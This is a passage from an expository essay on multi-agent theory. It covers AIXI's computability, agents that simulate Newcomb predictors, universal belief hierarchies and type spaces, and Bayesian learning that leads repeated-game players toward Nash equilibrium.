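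*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. This is no longer true when the environment contains another AIXI. The first AIXI might still predict the second well using a nearly correct hypothesis, but the theorems that guarantee learning assume that one of its hypotheses is correct.

### Settling for nearly optimal actions

A less exact agent might be easier to compute. Leike and Hutter find two reasons why AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, is not limit-computable.

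One problem is that two actions can be equally good. A program can compute guesses that converge to each action's value. If the values differ, the guesses eventually show which is higher. If they are equal, the guesses may keep changing which action ranks first, so the program never settles on one. Either action would do, but it is hard to find out that they are equally good. An ε-optimal agent avoids this by switching only when another action's estimated value is higher by a clear margin, which can happen only finitely often.

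The other reason is that some programs in the prior stop producing percepts, as if the world had ended. Hutter's original definition of value counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without further rewards. Under the original definition, the second action has the higher value. Computing this value also requires knowing which programs go on forever, and for some universal machines this means that even ε-optimal versions of the agent are not limit computable.

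If value is defined by the Bellman equation, it counts rewards up to the end of the world. Leike and Hutter prove that, with this definition, every universal machine has a limit-computable ε-optimal version of AIXI. The tolerance ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate. But they also construct an environment in which an exactly optimal agent that breaks ties in a fixed way would have to solve problems that are not limit computable.

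But a limit-computable policy need not be computable, and a nearly optimal AIXI can still lie outside its own class. Leike and Hutter build a prior that gives a large weight to an environment in which the observations encode a number n. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every later step if program n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. Under this prior, the better action's value is higher by at least 1/8, so any agent within 1/9 of optimal has to choose it. Such an agent's choices would reveal which programs halt, which no program can determine, so the agent can't be computable.

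### Adding an oracle

An oracle is an imaginary device that solves, in one step, problems that no program can solve. A halting oracle determines whether any given ordinary program halts. A program with access to one can calculate Solomonoff's predictions. To find M(x), it uses the oracle to check whether a second program, which keeps raising its lower bound on M(x) until the bound passes 1/2, would ever halt. It then does the same for 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the result, and so on, halving the range of possible values each time. Dividing M(xy) by M(x) gives the predicted probability that y follows x.

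When two agents with halting oracles interact, each agent's strategy depends on its oracle, so a prior over ordinary programs leaves both strategies out. The prior should instead cover programs that can call the oracle. But these programs can also run forever, and the halting oracle only determines whether ordinary programs halt. It can't do the same for the new programs, because one of them could use it to check whether it will itself halt and then do the opposite. To calculate the predictions of a mixture over these programs, an agent needs a second oracle, which determines whether programs with the first oracle halt. If both agents have the second oracle, they need a third to predict each other.

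The gap returns with every deterministic oracle, as Kusum explains. Given such an oracle, the best predictor for the class of hypotheses built on it makes predictions that are limit-computable with the oracle's help but not computable. Moving up to the halting problem for programs with that oracle makes these predictions computable, but also enlarges the class that an equal opponent can draw on. A single device that combined infinitely many levels would still be a deterministic oracle, so it would have the same gap. (An oracle that may answer some questions at random can avoid it.)

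An agent on any level can still use its greater computing power to model and predict agents on the levels below, which can't model it in return.

### When the stronger agent loses

In matching pennies, the agent with more computing power benefits. If the weaker agent is a deterministic program, the stronger one runs it, sees which side it will show, and wins every round. The weaker agent can protect itself only by flipping a coin that the other can't predict.

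In other games, the weaker agent benefits. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose a human plays against a machine that can simulate the human and gives the best reply. If the human writes 9, the machine's best reply is 1, so a human who knows this can write 9 and get it. If the machine couldn't simulate anyone, it might have written 5 instead.

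In both games, the stronger agent effectively moves second, because simulation shows it the other player's move. This is an advantage in matching pennies, but in Slepnev's game the first player can claim most of the money and leave the second to accept the rest.

The best-known example is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A highly accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out Nozick's two arguments. The first is that an agent that takes both boxes will probably find the opaque one empty, so it should take only the opaque one. The second is that the contents are already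 fixed, and taking both pays $1,000 more whatever they are, so the agent should take both.

In "agent simulates predictor", which Gary Drescher proposed, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent, but it understands how the agent makes decisions and knows that the agent can run the predictor. The agent reasons as follows:

1. It simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
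2. It now treats the contents as a known fact, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
3. It takes both.

The predictor can foresee this without a simulation. It leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent that couldn't simulate the predictor and predictably took only the opaque box would have got $1,000,000.

### Two replies

Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes and holds everything else fixed. On this view, the extra computing power doesn't cause the agent's low payoff. A causal agent takes both boxes even if it can't simulate anything, because its choice doesn't affect what is already in them. The predictor rewards a different kind of agent, and once the opaque box is empty, no choice pays more than $1,000.

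A causal agent would want to commit itself to taking one box before the prediction if it could. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that such a commitment doesn't cover every case. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on a copy of the agent's original code made earlier. The agent can't causally affect the copy, so it sees no gain in committing itself, even though the predictor could have worked out from the copy that the agent would commit. Causal decision theorists can reply that this again shows only that some predictors reward irrationality. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a single choice in the situation as it stands, or the rule that produced the choice and that the predictor responded to.

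Soares and Fallenstein describe two ideas behind updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. First, the agent picks the strategy that is best overall before taking its observations into account. Second, it treats its choice as fixing the output of its algorithm wherever that output matters, including in a predictor's reasoning. The agent therefore takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Soares and Fallenstein add that nobody has a fully satisfactory way to make the second idea precise.

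Drescher posed his problem as a challenge to this theory. Ignoring observations doesn't help an agent that can calculate the prediction without observing anything. The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* works through a formal model in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic with no limit on proof length, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with a limit. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this about ZFC.

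If the agent has the stronger axioms and the limited search, it can't follow the predictor's whole calculation, but it can prove that the predictor will get the answer right. It concludes that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one. If the agent instead has the weaker axioms and the larger search, it can follow the predictor's calculation to the end. It finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 if the opaque box is full, or $1,000 if it is empty, and no proof that taking one pays $1,000,000. So it takes both, and the predictor proves that it will. A comment on the post argues that this may be the right choice, because the agent can't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent.

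*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes that the agent calculate for a short time and then commit to a strategy for using whatever it works out later. The predictor has enough computing power to follow this first stage, so the agent does best to choose "take one box, whatever I later calculate", and the predictor fills the box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only one, the agent can take both boxes almost 5% of the time and still find the box filled.

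Under this strategy, the agent leaves $1,000 behind even if it later calculates that the opaque box is empty. With an accurate predictor this situation never arises, but a causal decision theorist would still call the strategy irrational. The post calls the method a "dirty trick" because it depends on when the first stage ends. The agent chooses its strategy from poor beliefs if the stage is too short, and already knows the prediction and takes both boxes if it is too long. The post gives no general rule for choosing when to end the stage.

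## Can beliefs about beliefs be written down completely?

Game theorists avoid the regress of simulations by describing what each agent believes without saying how the agent worked it out. Bob's beliefs are something else Ann doesn't know, so she assigns probabilities to them, as she would to the weather. The full description of her beliefs is endless, because it includes her beliefs about the world, about Bob's beliefs, about Bob's beliefs about hers, and so on. But an infinite description can still exist, as the decimal expansion of π does, whereas a calculation that never ends has no result. The remaining question is whether a single model can contain every such description.

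### Building the hierarchy

Let S be the set of possible facts that the players are unsure about, such as the payoffs of the game, and let Δ(X) be the set of all probability distributions over a set X. Oyama (2015), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, builds the levels for two players as follows:

X₀ = S

X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀)

X₂ = X₁ × Δ(X₁)

and so on. Ann's first-order belief is a distribution over X₀, the facts. Her second-order belief is a distribution over X₁, whose elements each combine a fact with a possible first-order belief of Bob's. Her third-order belief also covers Bob's second-order beliefs, and there is no last level.

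Each of these beliefs covers the facts and Bob's beliefs jointly, because the two may be linked. Suppose a coin is either loaded or fair. If Ann thinks Bob has examined it, she expects him to be confident that it is loaded only if it is. Separate probabilities for the coin and for Bob's opinion would leave out this link.

A hierarchy is coherent if its levels agree wherever they overlap. If Ann's first-order belief assigns probability 0.6 to the coin being loaded, her second-order belief must assign the same total probability to the cases in which it is loaded. In general, averaging out the top level of Bob's beliefs from her belief of order k must give her belief of order k − 1. *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* (Mertens and Zamir, 1985) also requires each player to be certain of their own beliefs at lower levels.

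### Harsanyi's types

Nobody wants to analyse a game by writing out infinitely many distributions. In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a shortcut. Each player has one of several types, and a type comes with a single distribution over the facts and the other player's types. Players know their own type but usually not the other's. Here is an example with two types each:

| | Loaded, other is type 1 | Loaded, other is type 2 | Fair, other is type 1 | Fair, other is type 2 |
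|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann, type 1** | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Ann, type 2** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Bob, type 1** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Bob, type 2** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

These sixteen numbers determine every level of the hierarchy. If Ann is type 1, she gives "loaded" a probability of 0.6. She thinks Bob is type 1 with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.2. A Bob of type 1 gives "loaded" 0.9, and a Bob of type 2 gives it 0.1, so her second-order belief is that Bob gives "loaded" 0.9 with probability 0.8 and 0.1 with probability 0.2. For the third order, she works out what each type of Bob thinks about her. A Bob of type 1 thinks with probability 0.7 that she gives "loaded" 0.6, and with probability 0.3 that she gives it 0.2. She can work out any higher level in the same way.

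Some situations need infinitely many types. Oyama gives the type space of the "email game", in which the players' computers confirm each other's messages automatically. Ann learns which of two states holds, and in one of them her computer sends Bob a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost, which happens to each one with a small probability ε. A player's type is the number of messages their computer sent. If Ann's computer has sent n messages, either the last one got lost, which has probability 1/(2 − ε), or Bob's reply to it did. Whether her computer has sent two messages or three, Ann has the same beliefs about the state, about what Bob believes about it, and about what he believes she believes about it. The two types first differ at the fourth level of beliefs. The types with three and four messages first differ at the sixth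 level, so cutting the hierarchy off at any finite level would merge different types.

### A space that contains every coherent hierarchy

Harsanyi's definition looks circular, since a type is a distribution over types. It also leaves open whether some coherent hierarchy corresponds to no type in any table. Mertens and Zamir solved both problems by constructing a set of types T that, for two players, satisfies

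T = Δ(S × T)

up to a relabelling that preserves which beliefs are close to each other. Every type is a distribution over the facts and the other player's types, and every such distribution is a type. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave a simpler construction in 1993, which Oyama sets out in steps:

1. Take all coherent hierarchies.
2. By a theorem of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, the levels of a coherent hierarchy fit together into exactly one distribution over the facts and the other player's whole hierarchy.
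3. This distribution may still give some probability to incoherent hierarchies. Keep only the hierarchies in which Ann is certain that Bob's is coherent.
4. Of these, keep the ones in which she is certain that Bob is certain that hers is coherent, and so on without end.

The hierarchies that survive every round form T. Any other type space on the same facts, such as the table above, fits inside T with its beliefs unchanged, so T is called the universal type space.

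The construction needs conditions on S. Mertens and Zamir assume that S is compact, which roughly means that it has no missing edge points and doesn't stretch off to infinity. Brandenburger and Dekel assume that S is a complete separable metric space. This means that distances between points are defined, sequences whose terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another have a limit in S, and some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Any finite S meets both conditions.

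Under Brandenburger and Dekel's conditions, T can be large enough to match Δ(S × T). A distribution's values on countably many sets determine the whole distribution, so there are only as many distributions as real numbers, and T can be that large. Cantor's theorem, that a set always has more subsets than elements, therefore doesn't imply that there are more beliefs about types than types.

Without such conditions, some coherent hierarchies don't correspond to any type. Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, construct one from a sequence of shrinking sets of numbers that have no number in common. Each finite level requires a number to lie only in the sets up to some point, but a distribution that combined all the levels would require it to lie in every set, which is impossible. They show that a universal type space still exists without these conditions, but that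 it may leave out some coherent hierarchies.

Even where T contains every hierarchy, it doesn't give Ann a grain of truth about Bob. T is uncountable, and a distribution can give positive probability to at most countably many points, so whatever Ann believes, she gives probability zero to almost all of Bob's possible types.

### Knowledge has no universal space

*Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) proves that with at least two players and two possible facts, no knowledge space contains all the others, even though knowledge might seem simpler than probability because a player either knows something or doesn't. A knowledge space is the standard model of what players know. For each player, it divides the possible states of the world into groups. The player can tell which group the actual state is in but not which state in the group it is, and so knows whatever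 is true throughout the group.

They trace the difference between probability and knowledge to what happens after all the finite levels. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob has picked some whole number. Her probability that it is below k must then approach 1 as k grows, so her probabilities for the separate cases determine her probability for the limit. But she can know that the number is finite without knowing, for any k, that it is below k, so what she knows about each finite case doesn't determine what she knows about the limit.

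The proof uses two players who are sober at some levels and drunk at others. A player who is sober at level 0 knows how the coin landed, one who is sober at level 1 knows whether the other was sober at level 0, and so on. Each player is eventually drunk at all the remaining finite levels. At a further level, beyond all the finite ones, a sober player knows whether the other's final drunk stretch began at an even or an odd level. Players can't work this out from the finite levels, because a player who is drunk from level 10 onwards can't rule out that the other's final stretch began later.

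The construction can continue past this level through any infinite ordinal, a number that mathematicians use to count beyond the finite. For any knowledge space proposed as universal, Heifetz and Samet can build another that needs a longer description and doesn't fit into the proposed one.

The result doesn't depend only on the contrast between knowledge and probability. If players' probabilities only have to add up over finitely many events at a time, Ann can again be certain that Bob's number is finite while giving probability zero to its being below k, for every k. Meier (2006), in *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces*, proves that such beliefs have a universal space if players give probabilities only to a limited collection of events, but not if every set of states counts as an event.

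### A belief that Ann cannot have

In 2006 Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found a different obstacle, in the following sentence:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

Here "assumes" has a special meaning. In these models, Ann is in one of several states and Bob is in one of several others. Each player's state determines which of the other's states that player considers possible, and there is always at least one. Ann *believes* a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She *assumes* it if the states she considers possible are exactly those in which it is true. An assumption is her strongest belief about Bob because it implies all the others.

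To make the sentence precise, let D be the set of Ann's states x such that Bob rules x out in every one of his states that Ann considers possible at x. In these states, Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Now suppose that in state x Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

1. Ann considers at least one state of Bob's possible. In every such state Bob assumes D, so the states of Ann's that he considers possible are exactly those in D.
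2. Suppose x is in D. By step 1, Bob considers x possible in every state of his that Ann considers possible. But by the definition of D he rules x out in all of them, which is a contradiction.
3. Suppose x is not in D. Then Ann considers possible some state in which Bob considers x possible. By step 1, he considers only states in D possible, so x is in D, which is again a contradiction.

So Ann has no such state. The argument would fail at step 2 if Bob merely believed D, because he could then rule out x even though x is in D.

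Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if each player can assume every statement in the language about the other player that is true in at least one state. They prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language, which uses "and", "not", "all" and "some" to describe what the players consider possible. Cantor's theorem already ruled out models in which the players can assume every set of states. Their result is stronger because it also covers languages with only countably many statements, where a counting argument can't rule out completeness.

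They can also say where the gap is. In every model, a player is unable to assume at least one of these six statements, although it is true in some state:

- a statement that is always true
- Bob rules out nothing
- Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
- Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
- Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong
- Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong

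Game theorists who describe a game in first-order logic can therefore express something about the players that the players can't assume, even if both use the same language.

### What the paradox leaves standing

Several weaker kinds of completeness are possible. If the players only need to be able to believe each statement, each player can have infinitely many types, one for each state of the other player, with each type certain of its state. Every statement that is true in some state is then believed by some type. It is also easy to let Ann assume any set of Bob's states, by giving her one type for each set. It becomes difficult when Bob must also be able to assume any set of Ann's states.

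Models can also be complete for a language that has "and", "or", "all", "some", "believes" and "assumes" but lacks "not". In such a model, the players can express the opposite of D but not D itself. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) explains why removing negation helps. It shows that the argument produces a fixed point for any operation on statements that the language can express, meaning a statement equivalent to the result of applying the operation to it. No statement is equivalent to its own negation, so a language with "not" leads to a contradiction. Without "not", every operation can have a fixed point. The paper derives the two-player argument from a theorem that William Lawvere published in 1969, which also covers Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox and the halting problem.

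The universal type space avoids the contradiction because it has a type for every probability distribution, but not necessarily a type that assumes each set of types. The nearest equivalent of an assumption is the distribution's support, the smallest closed set (one that includes its own boundary) that has probability 1. If D were closed, some type of Bob's would have it as support, and a type of Ann's that was certain Bob had that type would lead to the contradiction again. In this space, the paradox therefore proves that D isn't closed, so no type has to assume it.

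### Moore's paradox or Russell's?

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "it is raining but I don't believe it" can be true, yet sounds absurd when someone asserts it. Ann's problem looks similar, since "Bob assumes D" can be true but she can't believe it. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, asks whether the two problems have the same source.

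Ann's paradox and Moore's share a form only in a generalised sense. Yamada shows that every statement an agent can't believe is equivalent to "this is true and I don't believe it", which has the form of Moore's sentence. But that holds for all unbelievable statements, so it doesn't explain much about Ann's. The two paradoxes also require different things of the agent, which is more revealing. Moore's sentence is unbelievable only if the agent has consistent beliefs and also believes that it has those beliefs. Otherwise it could believe that it is raining, mistakenly think that it doesn't believe this, and so believe "it is raining and I don't believe it". Ann needs only consistent beliefs. Yamada concludes that Ann's paradox comes from diagonalization of the kind in Russell's paradox. Diagonalization also causes the problem with programs that do the opposite of what is predicted of them,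 though Ann's paradox involves no program.

### What players do if they believe each other rational

A type space describes players' beliefs, and game theorists hope it also helps predict their actions. A player is rational if their action is a best response to their beliefs. The usual further assumption is common belief in rationality, which means that each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on at every level.

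The permitted actions can be found without writing down any types. The procedure first deletes every action that isn't a best response to any belief about the other player. It then deletes every action that isn't a best response to any belief about the other player's remaining actions, and repeats this step until no more can be deleted. In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce called the actions that remain rationalizable. Zoble (2025) explains in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* that in finite games these are exactly the actions consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality. In infinite games, whether the two sets of actions match can depend on the axioms of set theory. Zoble constructs a game in which they differ if one accepts the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than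 the set of real numbers.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is never a best response, so the procedure deletes it immediately and predicts that both players defect. In matching pennies it deletes nothing, because for each player either side of the coin is a best response to some belief about the other. Four types are enough to support all of these actions:

| Type | Shows | Is certain of facing |
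|---|---|---|
| **Matcher 1** | heads | Mismatcher 1 |
| **Mismatcher 1** | heads | Matcher 2 |
| **Matcher 2** | tails | Mismatcher 2 |
| **Mismatcher 2** | tails | Matcher 1 |

Each type plays a best response to the type it expects to face. Because all four do this, each type is also certain that the other player is rational, certain that the other player is equally certain of its rationality, and so on. The table contains the same four steps that Holmes and Moriarty's reasoning cycles through, but as a set of consistent beliefs instead of an endless line of reasoning.

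Common belief in rationality gives no prediction in matching pennies, because any of the four combinations of heads and tails can occur. The matcher is certain that the coins will agree and the mismatcher is certain that they will differ, so whichever types meet, one player is wrong. Neither has reasoned badly, because the modeller chose their beliefs, and common belief in rationality doesn't require those beliefs to be accurate. In a repeated game, however, evidence from earlier rounds can change what the players expect.

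## What do agents learn if each prior includes the other's strategy?

Agents whose priors include each other's strategies learn to predict each other, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer proved this in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) for players who repeat the same game forever. Each player only has to update by Bayes' rule, play a best response to its own beliefs, and start with a prior that doesn't exclude what the others will actually do. The players don't have to know each other's payoffs or believe that the others are rational.

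### The game and the prior

As in the earlier games, the players act at the same time and maximise their expected discounted payoffs. After every round, each player sees what all the others did (perfect monitoring). A player's payoff in a round depends only on that round's actions, and each player knows its own payoffs.

Before the first round, each player has a prior over each opponent's strategies. The mixture of these strategies under the prior is itself a strategy, and the player predicts as if the opponent were using it. As Wyeth and colleagues restate the theorem, a player's beliefs about different players must also be independent, meaning that the player doesn't treat its own strategy or one opponent's as evidence about another opponent's.

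A grain of truth is a prior weight w above zero on the opponents' actual strategies. The proof needs only a weaker condition called absolute continuity, which means that any event with positive probability under the actual strategies also has positive probability under the player's beliefs. This includes events that depend on infinitely many rounds, such as "the opponent shows heads half the time in the long run". A grain of truth implies absolute continuity because the player assigns a probability of at least wp to any event with true probability p.

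The converse is false, since absolute continuity can hold without a grain of truth. Suppose an opponent flips a fair coin every round, but the player is certain that the chance of heads in round m is 1/2 + 1/(4m). The probability the player gives to n tails in a row is the true probability multiplied by 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 and so on, a product that shrinks to zero as n grows. It eventually falls below any fixed positive w, so the player's belief contains no grain of truth. Absolute continuity still holds, by a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani that QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains. In this example, it holds exactly when the squares of the errors have a finite sum, which they do. If the errors shrank only as 1/(4√m), the sum would be infinite, and the player would give probability zero to something that is certain to happen.

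### Why the predictions become accurate

The first step of Kalai and Lehrer's proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If the player's belief is absolutely continuous, the largest gap between the true and the believed probability of any future event, given the history so far, shrinks to zero with probability 1. The player's predictions are then said to merge with the truth.

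The proof follows the ratio Zₙ, which is the true probability of the first n rounds divided by the probability that the player gave them:

1. By the player's own beliefs, the expected value of the ratio after the next round equals its present value. A quantity with this property that never goes below zero converges with probability 1.
2. Absolute continuity ensures that, under the actual strategies, the limit Z is finite and above zero.
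3. After n rounds, the true probability of a whole continuation, relative to the believed one, is Z/Zₙ.
4. As Zₙ approaches Z, this quotient approaches 1, so the true and believed probabilities of every future event come together.

The last step requires most of the technical work, because the quotient must be close to 1 for nearly all likely continuations, not only the one that occurs.

With a grain of truth, w times Zₙ is the posterior weight of the true strategies, so Zₙ never exceeds 1/w. The posterior weight converges to a positive number, but not necessarily to 1. If another hypothesis prescribes the same moves after every history that occurs, the player never finds out which one is true, but it still predicts play accurately.

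Merging can take a long time. QuantEcon simulates two observers of the same coin. One initially gives heads a probability of 1/9, and the other gives it 8/9. Their priors cover every possible bias, and the simulation draws the coin's bias from the first observer's prior. The largest gap between their predictions about the future still averages 0.489 after 500 flips and 0.299 after 2,000. The gap closes most slowly for coins that almost never land heads, because the second observer's prior gives them very little weight.

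### How much error is possible

A grain of truth also limits the total error over the whole game. The usual measure of error is relative entropy, which is the expected value of

ln(true probability of the action / predicted probability of the action)

where the expectation uses the true probabilities. It is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. Adding these logarithms over n rounds gives ln Zₙ, and Zₙ is at most 1/w. The total expected error is therefore at most ln(1/w), as Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, explains. For w = 1/1000, the limit is about 6.9, even if the game never ends.

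If the opponent is deterministic, every wrong bet adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, which gives the earlier limit of nine wrong bets. The new limit also applies to opponents that randomise. With two actions, a prediction that is off by 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to the loss, so an error that large can occur in at most about 345 rounds on average.

In an unlucky run of play, the total can be higher. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) derives a limit on the total that holds with any chosen probability. For w = 1/1000 and a probability of 99%, this limit is about 212. The paper also shows that the logarithmic limit on expected future error applies again after every history, with the posterior weight in place of w. Absolute continuity alone does not provide a numerical limit in advance.

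An opponent can take advantage of the limit by imitating one of the player's hypotheses. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a firm chooses high or low effort while a new customer each round chooses a customised or a standard product. The firm's payoff comes first:

| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

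In a single round, low effort is always better for the firm, so customers buy the standard product and the firm gets 1. The result can change if the game repeats and customers start with a 1/1000 probability that the firm always chooses high effort. A customer buys the standard product only if high effort seems at most 50% likely. By the halving argument, a firm that always chooses high effort will face at most nine such customers. Even if they are the first nine, the firm averages at least 1.83 per round at γ = 0.99. An ordinary firm can therefore get much more than 1 per round by always choosing high effort. Customers learn to predict this high effort, though they may be wrong about the reason for it.

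### From accurate predictions to an equilibrium

Once predictions have merged with the truth, each player plays a best response to beliefs that are nearly right about what will happen. Kalai and Lehrer call this an ε-subjective equilibrium. It may not be a Nash equilibrium, because a player may still be wrong about how the others would respond to a move it never makes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore treats the step to a Nash equilibrium separately.

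*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) carries out the second step for learning agents using a later result by Kalai and Lehrer, which turns one kind of equilibrium into the other. In the simplest case, the strategies are deterministic and the predictions are exactly right. The construction gives the players new strategies that produce the same moves as long as nobody deviates. If one player deviates, the others switch to the strategies that this player expected of them. The deviating player then gets exactly what it expected from deviating, which it had already judged to be no better than not deviating. So nobody gains by deviating, and the new strategies form a Nash equilibrium with the same moves as before.

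This construction needs perfect monitoring, because the other players have to see who deviated. It also assumes that each player's beliefs about different opponents are independent. If a player expected two opponents to make correlated random choices, those opponents might be unable to do so without a shared source of randomness. When the predictions are only nearly right, a similar construction gives an ε-Nash equilibrium with nearly the same play.

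The full theorem is that for every ε above zero, with probability 1, play eventually stays within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, notes that play need not approach the exact Nash equilibria in Kalai and Lehrer's strong sense of closeness, though it does in weaker senses. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) extends the convergence result to language-model agents that respond to one hypothesis drawn from their posterior instead of to the whole mixture.

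### Grim triggers in the prisoner's dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer illustrate the theorem with a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A grim trigger defects forever once either player has defected. Let g(t) be the grim trigger that cooperates for t rounds and then defects even if the other player hasn't, and let g(∞) be the one that never defects first.

Suppose each player gives g(∞) a prior weight of 1/2 and each finite g(t) a weight of 2^−(t+2), so that g(0) gets 1/4, g(1) gets 1/8, and so on. Every cooperative round rules out one more finite strategy. After n of them, the posterior weight of g(∞) is 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ):

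| Cooperative rounds so far | Weight of g(∞) | Chance that the other cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

If the opponent uses g(∞), the total prediction error is exactly ln 2, or about 0.69, and only 0.03 of it comes after the fifth round.

With the payoffs used earlier and γ = 0.9, a player that plans never to defect first expects an average of 2.05 per round, compared with 1.3 if it defects immediately. Planning to defect after any other number of rounds is also worse than never defecting first. Both players therefore choose g(∞) and cooperate forever. A player needs a γ of at least about 0.62 to choose g(∞), because the other player might exploit it. If it were certain of facing g(∞), it would need only 0.5. Below 0.62, its best response is g(0).

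Wyeth and colleagues explain why best responses stay inside the class whatever weights the players choose. After any defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to defect forever too. Before any defection, the only possible history of each length is one in which both players have always cooperated. Deterministic best responses can therefore differ only in when they first defect, if ever, and each possibility corresponds to one g(t). For example, a player that is nearly sure it faces g(10) does best to play g(9), defecting one round earlier.

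If a player with γ = 0.9 meets one with γ = 0.5, the first player chooses g(∞) and the second chooses g(0). The first player gets nothing in round one, learns that its opponent defects, and defects from then on. Play matches an equilibrium from round two on.

### What the players may never learn

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. If γ stays at 0.9 but both players give 95% of their prior to g(0) and 5% to g(∞), defecting immediately has an expected value of 1.02, slightly more than the 1.005 from waiting to see what the other does. Both defect and get 1 in every round, instead of the 3 they would have got with the earlier prior. Both priors contain a grain of truth, and the players' predictions come true under each.

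Players also don't necessarily learn what would happen if they acted differently. Suppose one player uses g(∞) and believes the other does too, but the other would actually cooperate whatever happened. They cooperate in every round, so the first player never discovers that it could defect forever and get 5 per round instead of 3. Their strategies aren't a Nash equilibrium, but they make the same moves as they would in the equilibrium where both use g(∞). The first player's prior gives no weight to unconditional cooperation, but it is still absolutely continuous because it gives the moves that actually occur a probability of at least 1/2.

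The theorem also takes the priors as given. Its condition holds if each player starts out certain of the other's equilibrium strategy, but then they have nothing to learn. Norman regards the grain of truth as a weaker form of the coordination in beliefs that a Nash equilibrium requires. This seems fair for the grim triggers, which work because both players consider the same narrow class of strategies, none of which ever forgives. Impossibility theorems show how hard it is to get a grain of truth with broader classes, though reflective oracles make it possible for one such class.

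### Two players who never meet

A player can sometimes learn enough without absolute continuity. QuantEcon considers an observer with a smooth prior over all possible biases of a coin. The observer's prediction for the next flip converges to the true bias, but its predictions about the whole future never merge with the truth, because it gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being exactly that bias. A player who discounts the future cares little about such distant events, and Norman points out that a weaker kind of merging is then enough.

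But a prior that looks equally open-minded can also fail completely. Suppose two players each get 1 if they show the same side of a coin and 0 if they don't. Each believes that the other flips a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and allows for every possible bias. The first player starts as if it had already seen 1 head and 1.5 tails, and the second as if it had seen 1.5 heads and 1 tail. Each shows the side that it thinks the other is more likely to show:

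| Round | First player's forecast of heads | First shows | Second player's forecast of heads | Second shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | tails | 0.60 | heads |
| 2 | 0.57 | heads | 0.43 | tails |
| 3 | 0.44 | tails | 0.56 | heads |
| 4 | 0.55 | heads | 0.45 | tails |

This continues forever, and the players never match. Each player alternates perfectly between heads and tails, but the other can't learn this because its prior contains only coins. Their forecasts approach 1/2 but are always on the wrong side of it. Each plays an exact best response to its beliefs, since it thinks its moves don't affect the other's coin. If either flipped a fair coin instead, both would win half the time.

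Adding the missing hypothesis to both priors doesn't help. Suppose each player gives 1/1000 weight to the other's alternating sequence. After six rounds, each trusts the pattern enough to act on it, so in round seven both switch sides and miss each other again. The hypothesis was correct when the opponent considered only coin flips, but it becomes false when the opponent also learns the pattern and switches in response.

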